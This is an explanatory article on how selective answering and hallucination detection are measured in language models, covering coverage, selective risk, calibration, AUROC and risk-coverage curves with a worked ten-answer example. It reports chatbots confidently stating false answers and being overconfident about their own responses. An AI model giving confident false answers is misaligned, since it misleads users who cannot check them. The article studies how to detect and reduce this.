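# Selective answering and hallucination detection as tests of language models

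## The two tasks and what they share

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state falsehoods that read exactly like their true answers. Researchers call these hallucinations, though benchmarks use various narrower definitions. Two kinds of test measure whether the false answers can be identified. In selective answering, a model answers some questions and declines the rest, and the tester counts how many it answered and how many of those answers were wrong. In hallucination detection, a program scores each answer and flags the ones that are probably false. Both tests measure whether a model is more confident when it is correct, which accuracy, the usual headline number, does not show.

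Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, and left 2.6 percent unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and left 63.2 percent unanswered. Although o4-mini was more accurate, someone who couldn't check the answers would probably much prefer GPT-5-mini because it gave far fewer wrong ones.

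Accuracy gives no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion, and none said it didn't know.

### Ten answers

Both kinds of test start with a question and a model's answer, which is then labeled right or wrong. This correctness label can come from a person, a rule (such as an exact match with a list of accepted answers) or a grading model, which is another language model that compares the answer with a reference answer.

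Labels can also be wrong. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) graded answers by exact match, then had a person review 150 responses. Forty that exact match had marked as errors were correct. The sample was not random, so 40 in 150 is not an error rate, but it shows how much results can depend on the grader.

The next step is to give the answer a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. One way to get it is to take the probability the model gave to its own words. Another is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability it gives to the word "True". The score need not be a probability. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) includes a score that subtracts one probability from another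 and can be negative. Such a score still works in a test that uses only the order of the scores. Whether answers that score 0.8 are correct eight times in ten is a separate question, called calibration.

Finally, the system gives the answer if the score is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, for instance by saying "I don't know". Here are ten answers from an imaginary model, sorted by confidence, with the threshold at 0.5.

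| Answer | Confidence | Correctness label | Outcome at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | answered |
| 2 | 0.90 | right | answered |
| 3 | 0.85 | wrong | answered |
| 4 | 0.80 | right | answered |
| 5 | 0.70 | right | answered |
| 6 | 0.60 | wrong | answered |
| 7 | 0.55 | right | answered |
| 8 | 0.40 | wrong | abstained |
| 9 | 0.30 | wrong | abstained |
| 10 | 0.20 | wrong | abstained |

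Two numbers describe the result. Write N for the number of questions, C for the right answers the system gave and E for the wrong answers it gave. Then

coverage = (C + E) / N

selective risk = E / (C + E)

Coverage is the share of questions answered, here 7 of 10, or 70 percent. Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the questions answered, here 2 of 7, or about 29 percent. With no threshold, coverage would be 100 percent and selective risk 50 percent. Accuracy does not reflect this improvement. It is 50 percent in both cases, because the threshold held back three wrong answers and no right ones.

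At a stricter threshold of 0.75, the system gives four answers, one of them wrong. Selective risk falls slightly, to 25 percent, but coverage drops to 40 percent and the system withholds two correct answers. Above 0.95, the system answers nothing, and selective risk is undefined because there are no answers to divide by. A low selective risk therefore means little unless coverage is reported with it.

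### Who decides whether to answer

In the table, every question has an answer and a score, and the evaluator chooses the threshold afterwards. In 2023, for example, Ren and colleagues had Google's PaLM-2 answer all 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. They then ranked the answers by score and treated the lowest-scoring ones as if the model had replied "Sorry, I don't know". Because the answers and scores are saved, the evaluator can try every possible threshold without running the model again.

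In the other set-up, the model decides whether to answer or say "I don't know", and the evaluator counts the responses. The SimpleQA figures for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini were obtained this way. This is closer to what a chatbot's user sees, but it gives only one pair of values for coverage and selective risk, and the evaluator cannot see how the model would have answered the questions it declined. If the imaginary model had itself declined question 7, the evaluator would not have known that its answer would have been right.

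The distinction between separate and built-in rejection is older than language models. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls a filter that reads the predictor's output a dependent rejector. An integrated rejector is a single model with "reject" as one more possible output. A filter can be added to an existing model, but it is only as good as the confidence score it uses. Integration allows prediction and rejection to be trained together, but their effects can then no longer be separated.

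Comparing the two set-ups takes some care because one produces a single point and the other a range of points. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares the selective risk of the model that learned to abstain with that of the score-based method at the same coverage. It keeps only the questions on which every method gave a usable output, because an invalid answer has no meaningful confidence score.

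Terven and colleagues tried both approaches with the same starting model, Qwen3-14B, on 2,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to reply with either an answer or "IDK". In the second, they left the model unchanged, scored its answers in a separate step, and released only those that scored above a threshold. The scorer was either the original model, scoring its own answers, or a "selector", a copy trained further on 8,000 answers labeled for correctness. The results below are averages over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85.

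| Method | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with the threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning variants | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Filter using the original model's own score | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Filter using the selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

On average, the selector does better than the plain filter on both counts, but its advantage differs by threshold. At the 0.65 threshold, both filters answered roughly 40 percent of questions, and the selector lowered selective risk from 23.0 to 16.2 percent. At 0.85, the plain filter released only two answers out of 2,000, so almost any selector would have raised coverage. The reinforcement-learning results varied widely with the random seed, and those runs had a small training budget that did not match the selector's, so the table is weak evidence against teaching models to abstain. The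 selector also generalized poorly to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, where 43 percent of the answers it released were wrong.

### The same score turned upside down

Hallucination detection can use the same confidences as selective answering. Subtracting each confidence in the ten-answer table from 1 gives a risk score, and the detector flags every answer whose score is above 0.5. It flags answers 8, 9 and 10, the same ones that the selective system withheld. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) sets up both tasks this way, using one risk score to detect hallucinations and to decide whether the system answers.

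Detection and selective answering use different denominators, so a detection report on the ten answers would sound rather better than a selective-answering report, though both would be correct. The detection report would show that the detector caught three of the five false answers and raised no false alarms. The selective-answering report would show that two of the seven released answers were wrong.

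Researchers run both evaluations on the same signal. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used the average log-probability of the words in an answer. This signal detected hallucinations with an AUROC between 0.725 and 0.858 on six small Llama and Qwen3 models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. When used to decide whether to answer, the signal lowered the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage by 7 to 28 percent compared with a model that does not select.

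A score that detects hallucinations well can still work poorly for deciding which questions to answer. Phillips and colleagues tested semantic entropy, a method from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). It samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B, it had a respectable AUROC of 0.844. But for many questions all the samples agreed, so right and wrong answers both scored zero and no threshold could separate them. With another model, on biomedical questions, scores of this family could bring selective risk down to 15 percent only by declining nearly everything. Adding a score from a classifier trained on labelled examples eased the problem. All four models in the study were small, between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may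 fail differently.

The imaginary model has a milder form of the same problem. Answer 3 is wrong at a confidence of 0.85, so to keep fewer than one in five released answers wrong, one can release only the first two.

### Where the tasks part

Selective answering assumes that the model can still withhold its answer. If the text already exists, as with a published article or a reply that a user has read, a detector can trigger a warning or a human check, but coverage does not apply. The boundary between the tasks is a bit blurry; for example, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, count hiding a text that the model has already generated as abstaining.

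A detector may also judge text that another model wrote, often without access to that model's internal numbers. In the 2023 experiments, Ren and colleagues could not test some of their scores on GPT-3, because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely words or word pieces. They could not test any on GPT-4, because the interface returned no probabilities for it. A detector that works from the words alone may do very well, but its success shows the detector's ability and leaves open whether the confidence of the model that wrote the text tracked its correctness.

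Other tasks come with a source document, such as a news article to summarise. For these, the label usually means "supported by the source" rather than "true", so a summary that repeats a mistake in the article counts as supported even though it is false. The 2022 study by Ren and colleagues included a model that judges whether a summary follows from its article. On BBC news, this model's judgements agreed with human quality ratings somewhat better than the summariser's own confidence did (rank correlations of 0.34 and 0.26).

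Abstention is broader than detection in one respect, because a model can have reasons to decline a question other than that it may not know the answer. That is the only reason in the example, since all ten questions have right answers, but real users also ask questions with false premises, such as who first walked on Saturn. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) treats "is my answer correct?" and "can anyone answer this?" as separate judgements that need separate signals. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) adds human values, since a model may know how to answer a harmful request and still be right to decline.

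### From the reject option to selective generation

The idea of a machine that may decline to answer comes from pattern recognition. C. K. Chow wrote about it in 1957 in work on character recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out his optimum rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections.

The rule follows from a short calculation. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for a rejection, where c is between 0 and 1. If the best answer has probability p of being right, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − p. Answering is therefore better than rejecting when 1 − p is less than c, or equivalently when p is greater than 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the machine should answer when p is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine only needs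 to determine whether p exceeds 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. In practice a system has to estimate them, and Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two ways the estimate fails. An input may be ambiguous, so that even plenty of training data would not settle the right answer, or it may be novel, so unlike the training data that the system's confidence means little.

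*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) strongly influenced the vocabulary of coverage and risk. It adopted the term "selective classification" and described such a system as a pair of functions (f, g), where f classifies an input and g gives the probability that the system accepts it. Coverage is the average of g, and risk is the average loss on accepted inputs, E[loss × g] divided by coverage. When g is a threshold, always 0 or 1, these become the counts used for the ten answers.

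They also asked whether a classifier could be certain never to err and still answer something. It can if the labels contain no noise and the true rule is one of finitely many candidates. The classifier then answers only where all the candidates that fit the training data agree. No other error-free strategy has higher coverage, and coverage approaches 100 percent as training data accumulate. With infinitely many candidates the guarantee can fail, and for linear classifiers some distributions force the system to reject everything. This strategy differs from setting a threshold on a confidence score, which was already the common method at the time.

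A year later, a wide audience watched IBM's Watson abstain from answering on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson calculated a final confidence for its best answer and answered only if that confidence exceeded a threshold. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2011), the threshold changed during the game.

Ren and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to generated text under the name "selective generation". They studied summarisation and translation, and used quality ratings instead of correctness labels because the outputs are seldom simply right or wrong. Their main concern was inputs unlike the training data. A model trained on BBC summaries sometimes summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". The model's confidence in its own text also predicted quality much less well on unfamiliar material. Its rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.256 on BBC news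 to 0.068 on chat dialogues. Adding a measure of how far each input or output was from the training data gave a better rule for when to abstain.

The 2023 work applied selective generation to general-purpose language models. The obvious score, the total probability PaLM-2 gave to its answer, had an AUROC of 0.398 on TruthfulQA. This is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and it means that false answers tended to score higher than true ones. Length was part of the problem, since each extra word lowers the total, but averaging over the words raised the AUROC only to 0.501. When Ren and colleagues instead asked PaLM-2 whether its chosen answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, the AUROC was 0.738.

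## Why calibration differs from telling right answers from wrong ones

The self-evaluation score that Ren and colleagues tested on PaLM-2 usually ranked true answers above false ones, but that does not make it calibrated, since a score can have either property without the other. This is easy to miss because researchers call a model "calibrated" for three different reasons.

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, is calibrated to its training text if the statements it produces with a given probability occur about that often in the text. A confidence score is calibrated to the hit rate if, for example, answers with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. This is the usual meaning of calibration, and the one used here unless otherwise noted. A chatbot is behaviourally calibrated if it follows a user's instruction to answer only when its confidence is above a given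 level, such as 75 percent.

### Why a model that matches its training text must err

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a base model states falsehoods. Their argument starts from a statistical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20 percent of the items in a large sample appear exactly once, then roughly 20 percent of further items from the same source will not be in the sample.

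Suppose the items are birthdays, and 20 percent of those in the training text appear once, perhaps in an obituary. About 20 percent of the birthdays in any further text will then belong to people whose birthday the model has never seen. A model calibrated to its training text keeps producing such birthdays at about that rate. But nothing in the text gives the date away, so the model guesses, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. In outline, the bound is

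hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

Here miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. The proof assumes that the documents are independent draws from an unchanging source and that each contains at most one fact and no falsehoods. These assumptions make errors less likely, so real text should lead to more of them. The result applies only when false candidates vastly outnumber true ones and the facts are arbitrary, so that knowing some does not help with the rest. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, or about national capitals, which the text repeats many times. It also does not explain the many book and article titles that models have invented, because real titles usually appear more than once.

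In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues derive a more general bound from a sorting task. Let V be the number of valid texts and E the number of plausible but false ones. Mix texts from the training distribution half and half with random errors, and label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Their Theorem 1 is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the probability that those texts have in the training distribution.

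The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half mixture. Each false text makes up 1/(2E) of the mixture, but if the sorter wrongly accepts it, the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. Valid texts that the sorter wrongly rejects also count for half as much in the mixture as in the training distribution. If δ is zero, the model puts as much probability below the cut-off as the training distribution does. Valid texts can account for at most V/E of this probability, since each has a probability of 1/E or less, and errors make up the rest. For an unseen birthday, no sorter can do better on average than a coin toss. Doubling that error rate of one half gives 1, so nearly every such birthday that the model states will be false.

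Theorem 3 applies this to questions, and lets the training data contain "I don't know" as a valid reply. Write s for the share of the N training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data. If each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from E + 1 candidates, then with at least 99 percent probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s = 0.2, E = 364, δ = 0 and a billion examples, the bound is about 19 percent. With a million examples it falls below 8 percent, so the usual summary, "at least 20 percent", applies to very large training sets.

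The bound is also nearly tight. In the proof, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to s. It memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text would and otherwise picks an answer at random. For an unseen birthday, it gives no date a probability above 1/365. This model cannot avoid its errors, but they are very easy to detect, because a rule that withheld every low-probability date would remove all of them, along with the occasional lucky guess. The theorem, which limits what a base model generates, therefore does not limit how well a confidence score can find the errors afterwards.

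### Why abstaining escapes the bound

Base models should have a small δ because they are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of this loss as one scales the probabilities above the cut-off up or down. If δ is not zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, so training should reduce δ towards zero. However, a small δ does not show that a model knows anything, because a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of exactly zero.

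Suppose a model has learned to abstain, its training text always gives a date, and 20 percent of the questions concern birthdays it has not seen. The model gives the memorised date when it has one and otherwise replies "I don't know", so it makes no errors. All its probability lies above the cut-off, but only 80 percent of the training distribution's does, which makes δ 0.2. Subtracting δ from s gives zero, so the theorem still holds but does not rule out a model that makes no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a cruder example, a database of stored answers with a calculator attached that replies "I don't know" to everything else. The "must" in the earlier paper's title applies to models that imitate their training text, and Kalai and Vempala warn against reading it as a claim that hallucination is inevitable.

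Experiments support the general relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating a small part of the training data, as little as 5 percent. This cut hallucination by up to 40 percent, and the reduction was significant in six of the eight configurations. The coefficients varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

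### Measuring confidence against the hit rate

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with results group by group. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / N) × |share right in bin − mean confidence in bin|

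*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, a common choice.

In the ten-answer example, mean confidence is 0.625 and accuracy is 0.5, so the imaginary model is overconfident by 0.125. That is also its ECE if all the answers go in one bin. With five equal bins the ECE is 0.135, and with ten it is 0.305 (counting a value on a boundary in the higher bin). The ECE rises even though the model is the same, because most of the ten bins hold a single answer, whose accuracy can only be 0 or 1, and this makes the gaps between confidence and accuracy large. An ECE from a small test therefore means little, and two ECEs are comparable only if the bins match.

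The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. Answer 1, which was right with a confidence of 0.95, adds 0.0025 to the sum, while answer 3, which was wrong with a confidence of 0.85, adds 0.7225. The ten terms sum to 1.7175, and their mean gives a Brier score of 0.172. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. The imaginary model does better despite its overconfidence because most of its high confidence scores fall on right answers. The Brier score therefore depends on both calibration and discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

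### Measuring the ranking alone

AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. The example has five right and five wrong answers, so there are 25 pairs.

| Right answer | Confidence | Wrong answers ranked below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
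| 5 | 0.70 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 3 |

The total is 21, and 21/25 is 0.84. Three of the four misordered pairs involve answer 3, the confident error.

The same number is also the area under a curve, hence its name, "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers released so far against the share of wrong ones as the threshold moves down from the top of the list. Each right answer moves the curve up by a fifth, and each wrong answer moves it a fifth to the right. The curve is at heights 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1 when it takes its five steps to the right, so the area beneath it is (0.4 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.84. The area equals the pair count because the height at each of these steps is the share of right answers that rank above one particular wrong answer. Neither depends on how common wrong answers are, which is convenient but can mislead when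 errors are rare.

### Two extreme models

Imagine two models that are each right on half the questions. The constant model reports a confidence of 0.5 for every answer. The overconfident model reports 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong.

| Measure | Constant model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.485 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.480 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated but useless for selective answering, since any threshold releases either all its answers or none. Kalai and Vempala mention a similar case, a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day. The overconfident model scores much worse on the first two measures, yet a threshold of 0.985 releases all its right answers and none of its wrong ones.

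The user still has to find that threshold. One who took the model's confidences at face value and accepted only answers with at least 90 percent confidence would receive every answer, half of them wrong. Chow's rule, which sets the threshold according to how harmful an error would be, needs confidences that are accurate probabilities. When a model discriminates well enough for a useful threshold to exist, good calibration lets the user choose it without a set of labelled answers.

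Neither calibration nor the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones shows how often a model is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, reports a calibration error that its creators call loosely indicative of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object with two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0 percent confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right but always reports 0 percent confidence has a calibration error of 100 percent.

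### Rescaling the scores

Calibration is often easy to fix. Squaring every confidence in the ten-answer example lowers the mean from 0.625 to 0.452, much closer to the accuracy of 0.5, and improves the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.161. The AUROC stays at 0.84 because it depends only on the order of the confidences, which squaring doesn't change, nor does any other strictly increasing function. For the overconfident model, a function that maps 0.99 to 1 and 0.98 to 0 makes the calibration perfect. No function of the constant model's score can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same score.

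Temperature scaling, the most familiar way to fix calibration, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It preserves the order of the answers when each has a single true-or-false score. When a question has several options, the rescaled confidence in the top answer also depends on how the remaining probability was spread across the others. Scaling can therefore change which of two questions has the more confident top answer, which can slightly change AUROC.

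Ren and colleagues report AUROC under the name "Calibration-AUC", citing a 2021 paper by Kivlichan and colleagues. The metric takes correctness as the label and confidence as the score, and Ren and colleagues describe it as a measure of ranking that is hard to game with temperature scaling. They had good reason to prefer it to ECE, which makes sense only for scores that are probabilities. But the name is unfortunate, because the overconfident model would have a perfect Calibration-AUC of 1 with an ECE near 0.5.

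### Acting on a stated threshold

A model can also show its confidence by what it chooses to answer. Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose stating a threshold t in the question. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds t and otherwise says "I don't know". (The paper mistakenly reverses the inequality.) The model never has to state a probability, and an evaluator can check its calibration by comparing right and wrong answers across several thresholds.

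A model can be behaviourally calibrated, or calibrated in the ordinary sense, without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The constant model would pass a test of behavioural calibration if it acted on its reported confidence. It would answer every question when the threshold t was below 0.5, getting half of them right, and none when t was higher. The overconfident model would fail at t = 0.75, where it would answer every question and get half of them wrong.

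### What post-training does

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by post-training, which includes training it to imitate good replies (supervised fine-tuning) and to produce replies that people or automatic checks prefer (reinforcement learning and related methods). The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a figure in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. It shows that the base model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often its answers were right, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

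Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They computed expected calibration error (ECE) from the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
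| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rose and calibration worsened in all six models after post-training. Expected calibration error (ECE) increased by 0.158 on average. Most of that increase came from the post-training itself, and 0.027 came from the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Asking the models to state a percentage did not help, with an average ECE of 0.39 for the base versions and 0.61 for the chat versions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a chat model was, on average, 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented as the user's, depending on how they asked. Moving the answer into the user's turn recovered some of the lost calibration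 without retraining. ECE does not measure whether the chat models also got worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Free-form answers follow a similar pattern. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the small ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version with supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had preference training did not.

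Nakkiran and colleagues link a model's calibration to its training text with its calibration to how often its answers are right. If a model is 70 percent confident on questions where it is right 60 percent of the time, it could lower its cross-entropy loss by shifting probability away from its most likely answer. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise that loss, so they push the model towards calibration, whereas training that rewards preferred replies does not. To make the correction, the model must predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. Long reasoning should make that prediction harder and so upset calibration even in base models. The researchers found this effect on mathematics problems, where base models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even though many samples gave a different one.

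Post-training also weakens a model's ability to match a distribution on request. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures the distance between a stated target distribution and the model's samples, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. For three models, the chat version's samples were further from the target than the base version's, by 0.15 to 0.34 on average. In the OLMo-2 family, the distance grew at every stage of post-training.

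Researchers disagree about whether lost calibration is a fault. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats it as damage that persists because developers optimise accuracy and seldom measure calibration, but Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". The two positions are compatible because the second concerns calibration to the training text, which a model has to give up in order to abstain more often than that text does. A model can abstain more often without reporting 90 percent confidence in answers that are right 60 percent of the time.

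The multiple-choice results are poor evidence that models trade calibration for fewer hallucinations, although Kalai and Vempala present the GPT-4 figure as consistent with their theory. When exactly one option is right and abstaining is not allowed, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of their bound without the miscalibration term δ, so a model cannot get below it by giving up calibration. The overconfidence on MMLU therefore seems to have no compensating benefit.

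Current chatbots also have trouble with stated thresholds. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions with thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more at the higher threshold, but at both thresholds all four gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by never answering. Either their internal confidence was too high or they did not act on it, and the scores alone cannot show which.

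## Measuring selective answering with risk-coverage curves

An evaluator who states a threshold in the question tests a chatbot at only one or two thresholds. With saved confidence scores, the evaluator can instead plot selective risk against coverage for every threshold. This risk-coverage curve shows how many more wrong answers a user must accept to get more answers.

### Building the curve

The imaginary model's ten answers, from most to least confident, were right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong. A strict enough threshold releases only the first answer. Loosening it one answer at a time adds a point to the curve at each step. The last column gives the selective risk for a perfect ranking, with all five right answers first.

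| Answers released | Coverage | Wrong so far | Selective risk | Selective risk, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 1 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 6 | 60% | 2 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 70% | 2 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 80% | 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 90% | 4 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 100% | 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

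The curve jumps at the third answer, falls as two correct answers lower the error rate, then jumps again. These dips make it harder to choose a threshold. At full coverage the ranking no longer matters, so the curve always ends at the model's overall error rate.

The usual one-number summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, computes it as a plain average:

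AURC = (1/N) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)

where R_k is the selective risk when the system releases its k most confident answers. The ten risks in the table average 0.272. The perfect ranking gets 0.177. A random ranking gets 0.5 on average, because a random selection of answers has the same expected error rate at every coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) offers a helpful reading of the number. If someone picks a target coverage at random, with every level equally likely, AURC estimates the selective risk they should expect.

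Tied confidence scores can distort the AURC. The constant model of the previous section gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, so its ranking depends on how the software breaks ties. If the software keeps the order of the file, and the right answers happen to come first, a useless score gets the same AURC as a perfect one. *ShiftGuard* avoids this by using the expected risk under a random order within each tied group, which gives the constant model an AURC of 0.5. Ties are common with language models. Phillips and colleagues, for example, got many zero scores from semantic entropy. Even after averaging, the curve passes through coverages that no threshold can reach, because a threshold releases either the whole tied group or none of it.

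AURC also depends on the size of the test. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that an AURC estimated from a finite sample is generally biased, though it approaches the true value as the sample grows. For a perfect ranking on a very large test, the area is r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the error rate. With r = 0.5, that is 0.153, below the 0.177 for ten answers.

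### Other summaries of the same curve

Excess AURC subtracts the area for a perfect ranking, which leaves 0.272 − 0.177 = 0.095. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, goes a step further and divides by the gap between random and perfect:

relative AURC = (AURC − perfect) / (random − perfect)

For the ten answers, this is 0.095/0.323, or 0.29. The prediction rejection ratio is 1 minus this, or 0.71. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one 0, and one worse than random below 0.

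Some researchers plot the accuracy of the released answers against the share of questions withheld. Accuracy is 1 minus risk, and the share withheld is 1 minus coverage, so the area under this accuracy-abstention curve is 1 minus the area under the risk-coverage curve, or 1 − 0.272 = 0.728.

Coverage at a required accuracy instead uses a single point on the curve, the largest coverage at which the released answers are accurate enough. At a required accuracy of 80 percent, the imaginary model can release five answers, so its coverage is 50 percent. At 90 percent it can release only two. The measure is easy to explain to a user, but on a small test one answer can change it a lot. If answer 5 had been wrong, coverage at 80 percent accuracy would have dropped from 50 to 20 percent.

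| Summary | Ten answers | Better | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.272 | lower | every coverage level matters equally |
| Excess AURC | 0.095 | lower | subtracting the perfect area removes the effect of accuracy |
| Prediction rejection ratio | 0.71 | higher | the model has both right and wrong answers |
| Area under the accuracy-abstention curve | 0.728 | higher | same as AURC |
| Coverage at 80% accuracy | 50% | higher | 80% is the accuracy the user needs |

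The area under a risk-coverage curve can rank systems differently than a single point on the curve does. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a policy that does best at coverages of 50 to 70 percent but falls behind at 80 percent. Its area is good, but another policy would be better for someone who has to run the system at 80 percent.

All five summaries also give a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong algebra answer. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *UtilityBench* that the summaries therefore can't distinguish two systems with the same accuracy and the same order of right and wrong answers, even if one system's errors are much more harmful. Fixing this requires a penalty for each error, which falls under scoring rules.

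### Accuracy, ranking and confident errors

AURC depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence scores rank its answers. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and assigns random scores has an expected AURC of 0.1, far better than the imaginary model's 0.272, even though its scores don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. AURC is therefore reasonable for choosing a whole system, since users benefit from accuracy, but misleading for testing whether confidence tracks correctness.

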